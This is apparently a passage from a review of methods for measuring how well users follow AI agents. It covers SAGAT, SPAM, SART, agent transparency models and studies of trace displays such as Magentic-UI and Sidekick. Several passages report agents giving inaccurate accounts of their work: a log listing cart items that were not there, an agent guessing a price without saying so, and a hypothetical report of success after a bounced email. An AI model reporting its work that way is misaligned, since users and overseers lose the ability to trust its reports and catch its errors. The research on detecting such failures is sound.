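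Each of the 31 participants in that study flew for 24 minutes, split into twelve stretches that varied randomly from one and a half to two and a half minutes. After each stretch, the task froze, the display went blank and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of situation awareness. The random timing keeps people from rehearsing the readings just before a freeze, and the blank display keeps them from looking up the answers. Published guidance on SAGAT recommends spacing freezes further apart, with at least three minutes before the first and three to six minutes between them. It also recommends keeping each freeze to two minutes or less, with about 10 to 15 questions.

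Finally, the evaluator compares the answers with the true state of the simulation when it stopped. The guidance advises against adding the three levels together, since a good perception score can hide a poor projection score. The form of the questions also affects the scores. Smith and colleagues' participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of 6 at each level, but guessing on yes-or-no questions would average 3. To allow for easy questions, the researchers scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then subtracted the share of all participants who had answered that question correctly. On a question that 90% of people got right, a correct answer therefore scored 0.1 and a wrong one scored -0.9.

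An evaluator of the calendar agent could do much the same with a dummy calendar and email account. The account's records would give the answers to the perception questions, and comparing sent mail with the invitation list would show who has yet to hear. To get the answers about projection, the evaluator would have to let the agent continue from the same point and see what it did.

### SPAM: ask while the work goes on

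Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) in studies of air traffic control. The simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator answers questions. The evaluator signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when they have a moment to spare, and the question then appears.

This gives two response times. The time from the signal to the acceptance indicates workload, because busy people put the question off. The time from the question to the answer measures awareness. Someone who already knows the answer replies at once, someone who knows where to look takes a little longer, and someone who has lost track has to search.

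Suppose two users of the calendar agent hear the question "Who still needs an email?" One accepts the question after two seconds and correctly names both client contacts three seconds later. The other accepts after nine seconds, scrolls through the trace and gives the same names after another fourteen. By SPAM's standard, the first user has better awareness because they answered faster after accepting, and they seem to have been less busy because they accepted sooner. If the screen had gone blank, as in SAGAT, the second user might not have been able to answer.

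SPAM is based on the idea that people do not memorise everything when they can look it up. This fits users of agents rather well, since they do not need to memorise a forty-step trace if they can scroll back and find the step that matters. The method's weakness is that the time taken to accept a question is hard to separate from the time taken to answer it. An operator who delays accepting the question can use the delay to check the displays, and will tend to answer at quiet moments, when awareness is best. Studies have also found that SPAM scores correlate with workload, which the time to accept was supposed to separate out.

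### SART: ask people how aware they felt

Both probe methods require an evaluator who knows the right answers. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, does not. R. M. Taylor developed it around 1990 from what aircrew said about their own awareness. In its full version, people finish a task and rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7. Three ratings concern the demands of the situation, such as how complex and changeable it was. Four concern the supply of attention, such as how alert the person was and how much capacity they had left. Three concern understanding, including the amount and quality of the information. The score is:

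**Situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)**

Suppose a person moves the meeting by hand and gives ratings that total 15 for understanding, 14 for demand and 18 for supply. Their score is 15 − (14 − 18) = 19. If the same person watches an agent do it, demand falls to 5 because watching is easy. The other two totals stay the same, so the score rises to 15 − (5 − 18) = 28. The person understands no more than before, but the score is nine points higher because the task is less demanding. Any comparison between working by hand and using an agent will have this problem, and a user who has stopped following the agent may find the task the least demanding of all.

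Most studies have also found no statistically significant correlation between SART and the question probes SAGAT and SPAM, although a few found moderate correlations, according to a 2020 review by Mica Endsley. SART scores did correlate with people's confidence and with the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. In one study, people answered true-or-false questions and said how sure they were of each answer. Those with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. People's ratings may also depend on how the task turned out. For example, a pilot who lands safely may remember having had good situation awareness.

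SART takes only a couple of minutes to complete. An evaluator who treats it as a measure of confidence can compare it with a SAGAT score to find users who are confident but wrong, and who are therefore the least likely to open the trace.

### Trends in a control room, and signals from the body

A nuclear control room shows far more readings than anyone could remember, and most of them don't matter at a given moment. Nathan Lau, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning therefore designed the Process Overview Measure (2016), in which operators report whether particular readings have recently gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Process experts select the readings that are meaningful in each scenario and decide on the right answers, since a temperature can fluctuate by a fraction of a degree without changing in a way that matters to an operator. In trials with a realistic plant simulator, the measure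 detected differences between experimental conditions that agreed with other results, and the experts' answers were consistent enough to use.

The idea transfers easily to an agent with a long list of jobs. It is better to ask users whether the number of clients without a confirmed date has gone up or down since they last looked than to ask for the exact number, which few of them would have any reason to know.

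Other researchers would prefer to measure situation awareness without asking questions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed studies that compared bodily signals with SAGAT, SPAM or SART. Ten of the eye-tracking studies used SAGAT or a variant, and four of those found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. This is a weak result, because a study that tests several eye measures is more likely to find a significant correlation by chance.

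Smith and colleagues attempted the harder task of predicting each SAGAT-style score from physiological signals recorded during the stretch of flying before it. Participants wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and blood oxygen. The researchers report how well the model predicted scores on data it had not seen using Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

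| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model choosing from all sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Six single-sensor models, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

All the models that used every sensor beat the 50 versions trained on shuffled scores, so the signals contained some information. Smith and colleagues say it may not be enough to be useful in live operation. Every participant also appeared in both the training data and the test data, and each score was an average over three neighbouring stretches, so many test scores shared stretches with training scores. A model could therefore have done fairly well partly by recognising a person or a phase of the session. Comparison with the shuffled versions cannot rule this out, because shuffling also destroys those links.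 A test on people who were not in the training data would be more convincing.

People are unlikely to wear sixteen electrodes for office tasks such as moving a meeting, so eye tracking is more likely to be used there. It records where people look, which is closest to perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

### What twenty users per interface can show

Even a good question can give an uncertain result. Suppose 20 people use interface A of the calendar agent and another 20 use interface B. The evaluator freezes the screen and asks who has not yet heard about the new time. Twelve users of A (60%) and 17 users of B (85%) answer correctly.

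The difference is 25 percentage points, which looks like a clear win for B. But another 40 people would give somewhat different numbers. The usual approximate formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.136,

or 13.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of 25 gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 52 points. B might be far better than A, or very slightly worse. The result is a reason to run a larger test, but it does not settle which interface is better.

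If the true difference is 25 points, the evaluator would need about 50 people per interface for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Estimating the difference to within 10 points would take about 140 people per interface.

If 20 people use each interface and answer ten questions each, the 200 answers per interface are not independent pieces of evidence, because someone who was daydreaming will get most of their ten wrong. The evaluator needs an analysis that accounts for who gave which answers. Testing 15 questions separately creates a different problem. If the interfaces are equally good and the answers to different questions are independent, there is still about a 54% chance that at least one question will show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold.

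Guessing distorts the figures further. With a yes-or-no question, 12 correct answers out of 20 would be the expected result if four people knew the answer and the other 16 guessed. The 17 correct answers for B would correspond to 14 people who knew and six who guessed. An open question such as "Who?" is much harder to guess correctly.

### How well SAGAT and SPAM have done

Mica Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, published online in 2019, provides the largest body of evidence on the two probe methods. It favours SAGAT, which Endsley devised. The figures come from studies by many research groups, so they are still useful, but her connection to SAGAT is a reason to examine how she counted.

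One count compared the measures' sensitivity, the share of studies in which each detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as between experts and novices or between two levels of automation. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had used it as intended, with proper freezes, separate scores for levels or questions, and enough participants. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%.

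The gap between the two methods is large enough to take seriously, but the absolute figures are less trustworthy. Studies that find no difference are less likely to be published, and a count of successes doesn't show how large the differences were. There is also no independent way to know that awareness differed in all those studies.

Endsley also examined whether awareness scores correlate with task performance, but the method of counting results had a serious problem. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the papers and found that Endsley had given a paper the full score if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, regardless of how many others were not. The average correlation also excluded those that were not at least close to significance.

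Studies can get such a score very easily. A study with the median sample size of 24 people has about a 41% chance of getting a significant result when the true correlation is 0.29. If it tests three independent correlations of that size, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 79%. Even if there were no real relationship, at least one of the three tests would be significant about 14% of the time.

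Bakdash and colleagues could use 38 of the 46 papers, which contained 241 correlations, only 117 of them significant. The average correlation was 0.46 with Endsley's filter and 0.29 without it, so the filter had inflated the average by 56%. They also note that ten of the papers wrongly treated repeated answers from the same people as independent.

A later, fuller meta-analysis, Bakdash (2021), pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual effects. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive association. The relationship is therefore probably real, but a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance.

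A better SAGAT score therefore cannot replace a test with planted errors. The SAGAT score is useful after that test for finding out why users missed some of the errors, such as whether they failed to see a wrong address or saw it but didn't realise that it belonged to a different client.

### Whether the questions disturb the work

A measure that interrupts people might change what it is meant to record. In early experiments with fighter pilots, Mica Endsley stopped simulated air battles up to three times, for as long as two minutes, and found no effect on how the battles went. In the later meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, whereas 6 of the 15 studies of SPAM found some harm. SPAM lets people keep working, but answering a question while aircraft are still moving is an extra task.

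Those studies mostly compared one whole method with another, or with asking no questions. An experiment in which operators answered questions about aircraft separately varied whether the scenario paused and whether the displays went blank. Both affected awareness and workload. Hiding the displays worsened answers about specific aircraft more than answers about the general picture, as one would expect if operators rely on the screen for details and remember the general picture. So a freeze with a blank screen may leave performance unharmed and still underestimate the information people could have used a moment earlier.

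Nadine Sarter and David Woods raised a different worry in the 1990s: the questions are also hints. This is probably the biggest difficulty with an agent. A cockpit crew already know that altitude matters, but a user who hears "Has the agent emailed the client?" learns that the client matters and will check for the rest of the session. One precaution is to have a group of users who get no questions and see whether they intervene as often as the others. Another is to mix in questions about things that can't go wrong, or to save the most revealing question for the last freeze, when it can no longer affect what the user does.

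### Whether the concept is circular

John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could use situation awareness in circular arguments, explaining a pilot's error by a loss of situation awareness and then citing the error as evidence of the loss. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that terms like this replace one broad label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into parts that can be studied. They also argued that the terms are too vague to disprove and that people then apply them to almost everything. When an accident report lists "loss of situation awareness" as a finding, the phrase may mean only that someone missed something.

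Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They mainly argued that awareness can be compared with the facts, such as whether a pilot knows the aircraft's actual altitude. Awareness is also distinct from decisions and performance, because a pilot can understand a situation perfectly and choose badly, or understand it poorly and do fine until something unexpected happens. Their reply cited many experiments in which researchers had measured awareness separately from performance.

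SAGAT avoids this circularity because the evaluator scores the answer about the unsent emails before anyone knows how the task will end, so a low score followed by a bad result is a real finding. Accident reports are still circular, because nobody froze the task to question the operator and the investigator infers the lost awareness from the crash. A company that explained a misdirected email by saying that the user had "lost awareness" of the agent would be reasoning in the same circular way, and would be blaming the user for what may be a bad interface.

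The reply is also weaker on whether evidence could count against the theory. If a study finds no relation between awareness and performance, a defender can always say that the researchers measured the wrong part of one or the other. Bakdash and colleagues object to Endsley's filter for this reason. Endsley reasonably argued that not all awareness is relevant to all performance, but the filter used statistical significance to determine what was relevant. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.29, calculated with nothing filtered out, are a better answer to Dekker and Hollnagel than 0.46 was, because they could have come out at zero.

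Other critics agree that awareness is real but think Endsley put it in the wrong place. *State-of-science*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, sorts the theories into those about individuals, teams and whole systems. In the systems view, which Stanton and Salmon helped to develop, awareness is spread across people and their tools and arises from their interaction, so no single part has to hold all the information. In the calendar case, the mail server has a record of the bounced message, the calendar has the new time, and only the user knows that the client is already irritated. Each piece of information has to reach the person or tool that needs it in time.

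Researchers study this kind of awareness by mapping who or what holds each piece of information and how it passes between them. This is easier with agents than in a control room, because agents leave detailed logs. An evaluator could follow the bounce notice from the mail server to the agent and see that the final summary left it out, whereas SAGAT would show only that the user didn't know about the bounce.

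The individual view is still hard to do without. If a message to a client bounces but the agent reports success, a bounce notice in a log does not help the client, and the user is probably the only one who can fix the problem. The National Academies' account of team awareness is a workable compromise, in which each member needs the awareness that their own responsibilities require. The user would need to know that one client has not received the message, but not which button the agent clicked. Stanton and colleagues likewise favour matching the model of awareness to the problem.

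### When nobody is watching, or nobody knows the true state

Researchers have begun to use question probes with agents, as in the TaskVM study, but an agent's task may be too short for them. An agent would finish moving one meeting before the first freeze that the SAGAT guidance allows. The evaluator would need to use a longer task, such as rearranging a month of client meetings, or accept a single freeze per person and recruit many more people.

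Long jobs have the opposite problem. Suppose the agent spends an hour on that month of meetings while the user goes to lunch. If the task were frozen after twenty minutes, the user would know nothing about the state of the calendar and would score close to zero. That score would not be evidence against the interface, because being able to leave was the reason for using the agent.

Testing the user on their return makes more sense. With the summary and the trace on the screen, the evaluator could ask what has changed, what is unfinished and what needs a decision, and time the answers from when the user sits down. The time to a correct answer is SPAM's second response time, and the questions about change resemble those of the Process Overview Measure. Neither method was designed for people who have been away, so an evaluator would first have to check that users who answer quickly also catch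 more of the agent's mistakes. Some users could answer quickly because they believe a summary such as "All meetings moved" without checking it.

The true state is also harder to determine when an agent acts for a user than in a flight simulator, which records the exact fuel in every tank. A dummy email account records what the agent sent, but not whether a real client would have read or understood the message. An evaluator can only check whether the agent moved the right meeting by consulting the user's own note of what they wanted.

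Projection is the hardest part to measure. In Smith and colleagues' simulator, whether a tank would pass its limit in 30 seconds had a definite answer if nobody touched the pumps. An agent, however, may do different things when started twice from the same screen. The evaluator could save the state at the freeze, run the agent from there ten times and count how often it takes each action next. If it emails the client next in eight of the ten runs, "It will email the client" is a good answer but not a certain one, so it would be fairer to ask users how likely they think it is. This method covers only what the agent does. If the evaluator asks why the agent picked Tuesday, the only check on the user's answer may be the agent's own explanation.

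## Whether the user knows what the agent is doing and why

Users can be aware of the work, such as when a client review is scheduled, without being aware of the agent, such as why it picked Tuesday for the review. The reverse is also possible. A user who keeps the calendar open may know that the review is now on Tuesday at 10:00, but not that the agent is about to email the client. A user may also read the whole trace and know every step the agent took without knowing that the client is busy on Tuesday. Researchers have tested many displays meant to improve one kind of awareness or the other, and showing people more has helped in some settings but not in others.

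### Pilots who lost track of the mode

Cockpit researchers encountered this problem early, because the same input to an autopilot can have different effects depending on its mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares an autopilot's modes to those of a universal remote control. Someone trying to turn on a DVD player presses the power button and turns off the television instead, because the remote is in TV mode. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* describes this kind of error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes.

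On the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, one knob set either the angle or the speed of descent, depending on the mode. A setting of 3.3 in one mode meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, while 33 in the other meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, several times faster than the approach required. Investigators thought the crew might have confused the two modes. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

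Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected studies of how airline pilots use the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. Pilots sometimes misjudged what it was set to do, and one of the papers is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Greater autonomy makes this mistake easier to make. A remote control stays in TV mode until someone changes it, but a flight management system can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. A pilot can therefore press all the right buttons and still misjudge what the aircraft will do next.

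AI agents have modes too. An agent told to "Move the review" changes the calendar if automatic approval is on, but only proposes the change if it is off. A user who turned on automatic approval for yesterday's filing may forget that it is still on and expect to check today's emails before they are sent. An evaluator can test for this by asking users, just before they send a request, whether the agent will ask permission before emailing anyone.

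### The agent transparency model

Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed a model in 2014 of what an agent's display should show. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model has three levels, each of which adds to the one before. For the calendar agent, they might look like this:

- **Level 1, current actions and plans:** "Moving Thursday's 10:00 client review to Tuesday at 10:00, then emailing five people."
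- **Level 2, reasoning:** "Tuesday is the first day when all three colleagues have a free hour at 10:00."
- **Level 3, predicted outcomes and uncertainty:** "All three colleagues can probably attend. The client's diary isn't visible, so the client may not be free."

The levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what is on the screen. An experiment is needed to establish whether seeing the Level 3 message improves a user's predictions.

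*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two such experiments. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route, and seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its suggestions complacently. When the researchers added information that left the situation ambiguous, complacency returned and performance fell. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and access to the agent's reasoning made little difference. An explanation may therefore help most when people have few other ways to judge a suggestion.

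*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews the tests of the model and calls it "premature" to accept the model as validated. Task performance sometimes improved as predicted and sometimes didn't follow the order of the levels. The paper lists two experiments that reported on situation awareness, of which one found small effects that matched some of the predictions and the other found no effect. Designers had also put the same kind of information at different levels in different interfaces, so the experiments may not all have tested the same thing. These are good reasons to treat the model as a checklist of what a display could include rather than as a prediction of what users will gain.

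"Transparency" also has a nearly opposite meaning, which Skraaning and colleagues call "seeing-through". A technology is transparent in this sense when it works so smoothly that people don't notice it. Their example is a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically. Messages between the developers and the regulator indicate that the developers designed it to work unnoticed. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the function acted on faulty sensor data, killing 346 people. An agent that tidies a calendar in the background is transparent in this sense but may not be in Chen's.

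### Showing the work instead of the agent

Ecological interface design starts with an analysis of the physical and practical constraints on the work, which hold whatever anyone does. Designers then draw these constraints so that a violation is easy to see. In a power station, for example, the water flowing into a vessel must equal the water flowing out plus any change in the amount inside. A display that shows this balance as a shape will look wrong when there is a leak, even if nobody anticipated that leak and no alarm exists for it.

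In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the idea with six licensed crews in a boiling water reactor simulator. They built ecological displays only for the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one turbine operator per crew. Each operator used a copy of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version of those panels, and the ecological displays. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of the six scenarios. An expert scored each operator's actions in both the five to ten minutes before the first alarm and the 30 to 40 minutes after it, awarding points for actions that other experts had specified in advance.

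The ecological displays had a marked advantage when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm and the procedures didn't cover the developing fault. In the other situations, the differences were negligible. The theory had predicted that the advantage would continue after the alarm, while operators dealt with the unfamiliar fault, but it didn't. With six operators, a couple of unusual performances could change the averages. However, they were real operators from a plant identical to the simulated one, and detecting an unforeseen fault early is valuable.

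For the calendar task, an ecological display might list everyone invited to the review and show who has received the current time and who is free. If the agent left out a client, that client's row would stay red even if the agent reported success. The user would see the error without understanding the agent. But the display would not show that the agent was about to do something odd, because the calendar would not have changed yet.

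*From Task to Intentionality Automation* proposes ecological interface design for AI agents, using scenarios from cybersecurity and healthcare, but doesn't report an experiment. The approach is difficult to apply because designers must analyse the work beforehand. They can do this for a turbine, and probably for a calendar, but it is harder for a general-purpose agent, which may get requests on subjects as different as tax and holiday rentals.

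### Control rooms, ships and busy pilots

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. In the first two, displays showed what the automation controlling individual components was doing. This automation included interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and controllers, which hold a value such as a water level steady. Transparency improved the operators' performance in both experiments.

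In the third experiment, automation carried out plant procedures, and dedicated agent displays showed what it was doing. The benefit did not appear again. This experiment is the most relevant of the three to AI agents, because a calendar agent also works through a sequence of steps towards a goal. An interlock is either blocking an action or not, whereas a procedure has a current step, conditions and a next step, all of which the operator must relate to the state of the plant. The experiment can't show whether this difference explains the result, because both the automation and its display had changed. Skraaning and Jamieson reasonably advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents, but they do not conclude that transparency can't help there.

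In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret a system that plans how a ship should avoid collisions and running aground. The study used 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data the display showed. Greater transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It also cancelled the negative effect of complex traffic on comprehension.

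However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the benefits carry over to urgent tasks. A calendar user has time to read why the agent chose Tuesday if the agent waits before sending the emails. Otherwise, reading the explanation makes the user more likely to be too late to stop them.

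In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators do four cockpit-like tasks at once, including steering and managing fuel, while automation took over some of the work. A transparent display showed the automation's state and rationale, and an opaque one left much of this out. The transparent display increased workload, and the aviators showed better comprehension and projection with the opaque one in tests that included SAGAT. The researchers had expected transparency to reduce workload and improve awareness.

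The results most likely differed because the navigators only had to interpret the system, while the aviators had four jobs and the explanation was one more thing to look at. Someone who delegates a calendar change to finish a report is closer to the aviators. Vogl and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a task, which would suit this user better than a constantly updating panel.

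### Reading an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* covers three studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft Research, with 12 participants in each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary interface, which lists the agent's steps beside its screenshots. They nearly always got the right pizza into an online shopping cart. But they got the wrong answer in five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and in ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

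The second study compared three ways of condensing the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each format was tested on different tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks.

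In the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in a new display and compared it with the ordinary one. Each participant judged four finished answers with each display, for a total of 48 judgements per display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
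| Time on all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so effects on time can be compared with effects on confidence ratings. People who found an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives about −0.66, or −0.65 with unrounded figures and a correction for small samples. The minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

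The intervals matter more than these labels. The interval for finding errors faster includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study doesn't show that the display has no effect on it. Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, by 0.01.

The rows about found and missed errors have another weakness. The researchers balanced the order of the displays across participants, but they couldn't control who found an error. People who found errors with one display may have been working on easier questions than those who found them with the other. Several judgements could also come from the same person, so they aren't independent.

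The reported averages work out to 37 correct judgements with the new display and 35 with the other. People in this sample caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

A user may also need to notice how a website is influencing the agent. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked for marketing emails. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of dark pattern with 22 participants. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it if they disagreed with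 the agent.

In Tang and colleagues' table, supervision raised the share of people who avoided the dark pattern in ten of the 16 tasks, left it at 100% in four and lowered it in two. This supports a weaker claim than the one they report, which is that supervision made people less likely to fall for the pattern in 14 tasks. Some of the gains were large. For example, 80% avoided harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. But only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can account for a change of 9 percentage points.

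People often succeeded without recognising the trick. They tended to stop the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is sensible, but stopping had no consequences in the study, whereas a real user would still have to buy the item some other way.

Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention to whatever it selected. Participants said they hadn't noticed a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. One said of the products the agent passed over, "I did not even see other ones." On the calendar task, a user might carefully check the agent's Tuesday slot without finding out that Wednesday would have suited everyone better.

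### Following an agent while doing something else

*Sidekick* is designed for users whose attention is elsewhere. A small window shows a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour that changes from green towards red as errors accumulate. A second AI model sets the colour by comparing screenshots from before and after each action and checking whether the action had its intended result. When the user returns to the agent, the system describes aloud what has happened and replays the main actions.

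In the experiment, 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers made the agent introduce two errors in each column of 16 scores. Participants earned 3 points for each correct entry and lost 12 for each wrong one, which gave them a reason to check. They left an average of 1.31 errors with Sidekick, 2.51 with an ordinary chat window and 2.32 with a small text display that stayed in view. With Sidekick, they did not look at the agent significantly more often or for longer, and their arithmetic scores did not differ significantly.

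This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the Magentic-UI result, because users corrected more errors while they had other work to do. Sidekick clearly beat the small text display on total score, but its advantage over the chat window was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.079).

It is also hard to tell which feature helped. Many participants praised the colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three consecutive errors. If the planted errors were isolated wrong scores, they wouldn't have turned it yellow on their own, and much of the benefit may have come from the replays. Sidekick also paused the agent automatically at red. Testing a version with the pause but no explanations would show how much of the benefit came from users knowing more.

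### From seeing more to understanding more

Suppose a company adds a fuller trace to its calendar agent and concludes that users now understand the agent better. The argument needs five premises:

1. The trace is accurate.
2. It contains what the user needs to know.
3. The user looks at the relevant part.
4. The user can interpret it in the time available.
5. The user treats it as something to check, and not as reassurance.

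In the Magentic-UI pizza task, the log was inaccurate for one participant, who added garlic puffs and fries to the order. It recorded three items in the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed it. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by comparing the log with the application. This check doesn't work for the agent's explanation of its reasons, which may not match the process that produced the action.

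An accurate trace can still leave out information the user needs. The aquarium charged local residents a different price, and the agent assumed the family didn't live in the state. Only two of the 12 participants noticed this assumption. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. A trace that lists actions is poor at showing assumptions, sources the agent never opened and facts it looked for but didn't find. It may also leave out the agent's reasons. Thirteen of Tang and colleagues' 22 participants said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice.

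People also have to look in the right place. In the third Magentic-UI study, they often checked the parts where they could be sure of the answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors in other steps. Eight people in the dark-patterns study said they switched between Operator's written plan and its on-screen actions, and often missed actions as a result. The text display in the Sidekick experiment kept the same colour throughout, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine".

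*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when the system also recommended a decision. The calendar agent's list of everyone's free hours might therefore be more useful if it marked "Tuesday at 10:00" as the agent's recommendation, but the mark may also stop the user from considering other times.

The premise about reassurance is the weakest, because a better display can increase false reassurance. When people in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and it may well have been, even though the answer was wrong. In the third study, the researchers wrote the new display's requirements and annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the display showed a green tick even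 if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement.

In that study, people who accepted an answer with the ordinary trace had an average confidence of 5.05 when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so people who accepted a wrong answer felt as sure as those who accepted a right one, though the numbers are small. Sidekick reduced errors without significantly raising trust or confidence, perhaps because its colours drew attention to problems instead of confirming success.

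## Whether more automation lowers workload at the cost of awareness

Besides improving the display, a designer can change how much of the job the agent does. If the agent picks the new time for the client review and sends the emails without asking, the user should be less busy. But the user may know less about the arrangements and struggle to take over when something goes wrong. Human-factors researchers disagree about whether automation generally forces this trade-off, and part of the argument for worrying about AI agents depends on the answer.

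### Scoring workload with NASA-TLX

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. It depends on the circumstances as well as the task. Checking five emails between two phone calls can be harder than checking 20 on a quiet afternoon.

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from 1988. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based it on a review of ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues call it the de facto gold standard for measuring workload in human-computer interaction.

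The questionnaire has six scales, which evaluators score from 0 to 100. Five run from low to high, and the performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number is bad on all six. Suppose a user writes a report while an agent rearranges a month of client meetings, and then gives these ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
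| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 855 |

The unweighted score is the average of the six ratings, 270 ÷ 6 = 45. *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology* scores the questionnaire this way. *Assessment of operators’ mental workload using physiological and subjective measures* uses the weighted score for control-room staff in cement works, city traffic and power plants. For this score, the user also compares the scales in pairs and chooses which one mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times the user chose it. Multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results gives 855, so the weighted score is 855 ÷ 15 = 57, which is 12 points higher than the unweighted score from the same ratings.

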